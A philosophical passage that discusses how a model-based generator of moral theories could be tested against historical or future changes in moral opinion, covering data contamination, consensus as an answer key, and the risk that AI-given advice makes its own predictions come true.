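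Contamination would be a serious problem, because an ordinary language model's training data includes the outcomes it would be asked to predict. Developers would have to train a model only on old texts and make sure that these contained no modern commentary. They would also have few independent tests, because a generator could predict both the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote from one rule, such as "more people will gain equal status".

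It is also unclear whether later consensus is a better standard. The historical test uses our own opinions as the answer key, so our ancestors seem to have made progress whenever they moved towards our views. People living in 1800 could have run the same test on the Middle Ages and concluded that their own views were progress. Powers expects future philosophers to find obvious errors in our views too, perhaps in our treatment of animals. Opinion can also change because of wealth, war or propaganda, so a theory that predicted such changes would be good social science without necessarily being a good moral theory.

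Later opinion deserves more weight when we can say what improved. Opinion about marriage changed after women gained more chances to speak for themselves, and people who object to slavery today know far more about what enslaved people suffered than many of its past defenders did. On most accounts of morality, better information and the inclusion of those affected are reasons to trust a judgment. Constructivists can go further and say that opinion formed under these conditions is closer to what the correct procedure would yield. Realists can accept the same evidence but must add that even a well-informed consensus might be wrong.

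Developers could avoid contamination by testing predictions about the future, because no training text could contain the answers. A generator would produce a list of today's moral judgments that people will reject after learning more and hearing from everyone affected, and evaluators would seal the list for 30 years. But the wait would be too long for anyone who needs advice now. Also, if millions of people took moral advice from systems built on the generator's theory, that advice could move opinion towards the theory and make the prediction come true even if the theory were false.
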